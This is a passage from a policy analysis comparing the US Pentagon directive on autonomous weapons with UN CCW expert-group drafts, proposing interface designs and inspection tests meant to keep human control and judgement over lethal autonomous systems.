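The 2012 version, which Puscas quotes, required "traceable" feedback where the 2023 text requires "transparent" feedback. If "traceable" means that investigators can reconstruct the feedback later and "transparent" means that the operator can see it at the time, the new word suits operators better. The Vincennes tapes, for example, let Fogarty trace the airliner's altitude second by second, but the read-out did not make the climb obvious to the crew. The 2023 text covers records separately, by requiring that relevant staff can audit a weapon's technology and data sources.

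It also gives an example of what "readily understandable" means: the interface should make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take. The designs and checks below are suggestions, not part of the directive.

| Requirement | What a designer could build | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Show who does what | A line such as "Fires in 9 seconds unless you press HOLD" | Freeze a simulation and ask operators what will happen if they do nothing |
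| Transparent feedback on status | The weapon's mode, target, position and radio link, with the age of each reading | Cut the link without warning and time how long operators take to notice |
| Clear procedures for switching on and off | One control for each function, with a fixed meaning | Have operators switch to standby under time pressure and count wrong presses |
| Finish within the intended time and area, or stop or ask | Limits that the operator must enter before launch | Set a limit of five minutes, hide the target for six and see what the weapon does |

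If an inspector froze the simulation for 60 different operators and all 60 answered correctly, the inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such operators would answer wrongly. The directive sets no such pass mark and leaves test standards to other Pentagon offices.

The Patriot tactical director in 2003 ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that they would fire, and so would probably have failed the first check. The officer on the Vincennes who kept pressing buttons in the wrong order would have failed the third.

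The requirement in the last row comes closest to covering the missile that waited eleven minutes. But the directive ties the limits to what the commander and operator intended, and they had no intention about a wait they didn't know was possible. The requirement would be much stronger if the weapon could not launch until somebody had entered a time limit.

An operator also needs to know more than a system's "status". A screen can correctly show a missile's fuel, mode and radio link while labelling a school as part of a naval base. The rule on auditable data sources might address that error, but the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover software like Maven, which proposes targets but does not fire weapons.

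### Weapons that skip the senior review

Under the US directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. At the second review, they must verify that the interface meets the requirements. They must also verify that people have been shown to be able to exercise appropriate judgement with it, which is harder to provide than a description of the screen.

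Many of the weapons in the earlier cases would be exempt from this review. One exemption covers operator-supervised defences that protect bases, ships and other crewed platforms against very fast or very large attacks, if they target equipment and not people. Patriot's automatic mode qualifies when it protects a base against missiles. The armed services still have to meet the interface requirements for exempt weapons, but the senior officials don't have to check that they have.

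The exemption makes some sense for weapons that must fire too quickly for someone to approve, but their operators also have the least time to correct a mistake. The exemption also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. In 2003 the Patriot batteries were in an automatic mode meant for ballistic missiles when they shot down Nathan White's jet.

Under the US directive, a weapon counts as operator-supervised only if its operators can step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An inspector could test this by timing how long operators have to intervene. If shooting down even one airliner is unacceptable, operators must be able to stop the first interceptor. If they have only ten seconds to decide, the inspector would have good reason not to classify the weapon as operator-supervised.

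Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review, and the definition allows them to control "timing of when to fire" if the operator selects the target. The missile in the invented case would probably have been exempt, because the operator selected the launcher and left the timing to the missile. So would a Ukrainian drone that a pilot locks on to one tank. The drones near Bakhmut would not, because a general class such as "tanks" doesn't count as a target selected by an operator.

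The directive does not cover mines, including the Captor, the clearest example of level 10 on the automation scale. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

In 2019 the Congressional Research Service reported that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the 2012 directive, according to the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023). A Pentagon official who was asked about this at a briefing in January 2023 would not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed the review, but outsiders can't tell whether officials have ever sent a weapon back because its operators misunderstood the display.

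### The UN text and its status

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023, the parties told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). So the group could draft rules without first deciding whether they would become a treaty.

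The 18 December 2025 *Rolling text* from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) was one of a series of drafts. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another from June 2026, two draft reports and a final report, which the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The final report is an agreed set of elements for a possible instrument, not a treaty. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said on the closing day that the report creates no new legal obligations.

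The December draft covers weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, even if a person has set the target parameters. So a commander who tells such a drone to attack only tanks is still using a lethal autonomous weapon. The draft says States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own.

A designer could turn these limits into four boxes on the launch screen and block launch until the operator has filled them all in. An inspector could put a tank just outside the permitted area and a lorry inside it, and check that the weapon attacks neither.

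Even when area and time are limited, a limit on the number of attacks restricts how often the weapon can repeat a mistake. If one in 20 of a weapon's attacks hits the wrong kind of vehicle, two attacks would produce 0.1 wrong hits on average, and a hundred would produce five. The wording that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested in the final week omitted this limit. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the Red Cross asked for it to be restored, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate.

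The definition also changed. The December version covered a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components. The September version covers components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a person operating the system. The chair said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. On that reading, Patriot would fall under the definition even while its crew approves every shot, because it also has an automatic mode.

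In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the phrase "operating together" could cover parts of a network that are not weapons, such as a sensor or a program that analyses its data. Sari doubts that this was clearly intended. Still, this broader reading could be useful for inspecting interfaces, because an inspector would have to look at the analyst's screen as well as the operator's. The mistake in Minab, for example, apparently began in a database long before anybody launched a missile.

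The chair also explained that people count as having chosen a group of targets if it is a particular formation that the attackers picked out themselves, but not if it is a class of targets from which the weapon selects. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction.

### Who may change the mission

Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning while the weapon is in use. Changing the weapon's goal would therefore be a human task, though a missile could still plan its own route.

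The clause was still in the draft in the final days of the talks. Türkiye accepted it on the understanding that a weapon may still act by itself, for instance to navigate or protect itself, within parameters a person has authorised.

The draft does not define "mission parameters" or "significantly". The parameters are most likely the four limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks. To see what might count as significant, suppose an operator allows a drone to attack up to two tanks within a square kilometre over the next 30 minutes.

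| What the drone does by itself | Significant change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flies around a jammer inside the square | No | The targets, area and time stay the same |
| Attacks the second tank it finds and leaves the first | No | The operator left this choice to the drone |
| Moves each side of the square out by 100 metres | Yes | It can now attack across 44% more ground |
| Searches for three more minutes | Probably | A car at 60 km/h covers 3 kilometres in that time |
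| Accepts weaker matches as tanks because it is snowing | Yes | It may now attack a tractor |
| Turns away because a bus has appeared | It shouldn't count | Nobody is in more danger from the drone |

The change in the snow is the hardest to notice because the operator's screen still shows "tanks". An inspector could test the drone on the same pictures before and after a flight and check whether its output had changed.

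A percentage threshold would be easy to write into the rule, but a series of small changes could get round it. A drone that enlarged its search area by 5% ten times would end up with 63% more ground. Changes should always be measured against the person's original settings. A better test would be whether the change lets the weapon attack anyone or anything that those settings ruled out.

That test would also fix a problem with the draft's wording, which doesn't distinguish loosening a limit from tightening it. A designer who took the clause literally might build a missile that needs permission to turn away from a bus. But tightening a limit can also cause harm. An air-defence weapon that shrinks its own area may leave a town unprotected, so a weapon should at least notify its operator when it tightens a limit.

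*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers at a January consultation were worried about the word "significantly". Human Rights Watch (2026) told the September session to keep assurances that "only a human" can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. Deleting "significantly" would close a loophole, but a drone that corrected its boundary by a metre might then break the rule, so it would be better to define the word.

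Even a well-defined clause does little if the limits it protects are too broad. If a commander allows attacks on any vehicle within 50 kilometres for a whole day, the weapon can attack widely without modifying those limits. "Human intervention" could also be a single click to accept a change that the weapon proposes, and operators can come to accept such proposals automatically. To discourage this, a designer could show the old and new limits side by side and require the operator to enter the new one. An inspector could test for it by inserting some unreasonable proposals and counting how many the operators accept.

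### Turning off a weapon that nobody can reach

Under the December draft, states should also ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone with no radio link can satisfy the clause with a timer.

A timer is useful because it can deactivate a drone that has no communications link, but it doesn't respond to new information. If such a drone has a 30-minute timer and the operator learns after ten minutes that refugees are entering its area, the operator can't stop it from attacking for another 20. The deactivation mechanism also has to be safe, since a drone that destroys itself over a market may do as much harm as one that attacks there.

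A stricter design would make the weapon stop unless it regularly received a signal to continue. If the signal were due every minute, the attack would end within a minute of the operator ceasing to send it or the radio failing. Enemy jamming would also end the attack, so militaries are unlikely to accept this design near the front. It is much more reasonable for a weapon that searches a road used by civilians, where it may be better to lose the drone than to let it continue without human control.

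During the final week, states discussed wording that would require people to be able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Most weapons would have needed a working link to their operators to comply. Singapore objected that nobody can intervene meaningfully when an air-defence weapon has seconds to stop an incoming threat. This objection is good for interceptors but weak for a drone that searches for half an hour. The rule could exempt attacks that last less than, say, a minute.

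Even with a link, "timely" has to be defined in numbers. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second, the operator takes 8 seconds to notice a problem and press abort, the signal takes 2, and the drone takes 5 to turn away. The total is 15 seconds, so the problem has to appear when the drone is at least 300 metres from the target. A designer could mark that distance on the map. An inspector could introduce a problem at 400 metres and at 200, to check whether the drone turns away and whether the operator knows when it is too late to abort.

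The Pentagon's directive is stricter in one respect. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the intended time and area must stop or get further input from its operator, so a weapon with no link to its operator must stop.

### What governments and campaigners wanted

The experts ended their debate over human control by changing December's "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the older phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Britain argued that control includes more than what people do directly. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to modify both nouns. If control doesn't have to be human, a designer could leave out the abort button and argue that a geofence around the target area provides the required control.

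The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a position between these, telling the session that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a particular attack. It also insisted that the limits on targets, time and area are a minimum, while Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. An inspector can fail a weapon for lacking one of the measures only if all of them are required, rather than left for each military to choose from.

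The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two further rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, so soldiers inside a tank would still be at risk. Earlier drafts included the second rule, but the July 2026 version did not. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian use before the strike. Compliance with both rules would be fairly easy to inspect, because "person" and "bus" would be missing from the list of targets an operator could choose.

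Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that states should choose their own methods of human control. Existing law includes the duty to call off an unlawful attack, but it doesn't specify what an operator must be able to see to do so, which leaves the design of the interface open even among states that agree on the law.

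Austria, which wanted a treaty, complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had pushed through deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the final report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The number of states calling the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of states supporting a treaty halfway through the conference in November 2026. That count may not measure exactly the same commitment, since a state can want a treaty without liking a particular draft.

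### The November 2026 decision

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a treaty within a year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The conference, which ended on 21 November, accepted neither. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats could not agree to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting, emphasizes Russia's opposition.

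The parties will "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the work will continue until 2028 and that the experts will recommend whether the result should be binding. Because the experts also work by consensus, the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can block a binding recommendation.

The United States opposes a treaty mandate, but its own directive sets rules for interfaces that are more detailed than the December draft's. A binding treaty would be weak if it required only "understandable human-machine interfaces", as the December draft recommends, because a government could comply with almost any screen. A voluntary standard with a good test might protect more people if armies wrote it into their contracts, though they could also ignore it.

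### A simple screen could pass

A simple screen that hides a weapon's complexity, the kind Puscas warns about, could meet the requirements of both documents. If the screen for the missile in the invented case showed only the word "attacking" and a red button marked "abort", every operator would understand the word and know how to use the button. The manufacturer could then argue that the screen was understandable, reported the missile's status and had a clear procedure for stopping it.

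An inspector would have better grounds to reject this screen under the directive than under the UN draft, because "attacking" does not tell the operator that the missile will wait for a clear view. But applying the directive's wording might not reveal everything missing from the screen. The operator would still not know that the last picture was four minutes old or that the missile couldn't detect people.

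Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes the UN draft's provisions on interfaces and training because they help users understand how a weapon functions. An inspector should test that understanding by asking operators to predict what the weapon will do, rather than asking whether they find the screen clear. The questions should include situations in which the weapon behaves unexpectedly, such as when netting covers its target, because operators who have seen only normal attacks may predict those perfectly and still be wrong about unusual ones. Developers know many of these situations from their own tests and could be required to disclose them.

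Automation bias needs a separate test. The directive doesn't mention it by name, but under the December draft, states should prevent and reduce it "as much as possible". An inspector could give one group of operators a wrong recommendation and another group the same evidence without it. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second attacked the wrong target, the recommendation would account for most of the first group's errors. A warning label should count as a remedy only if the same test shows that it reduces those errors.

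Adding information to the screen does not always help, because the operator may not have time to read it. If each status line takes two seconds to read, a display of 12 lines takes 24 seconds, and a Patriot operator with ten seconds to veto could read only five lines. The designer has to decide which five come first, and the inspector has to run the test with a ten-second limit.
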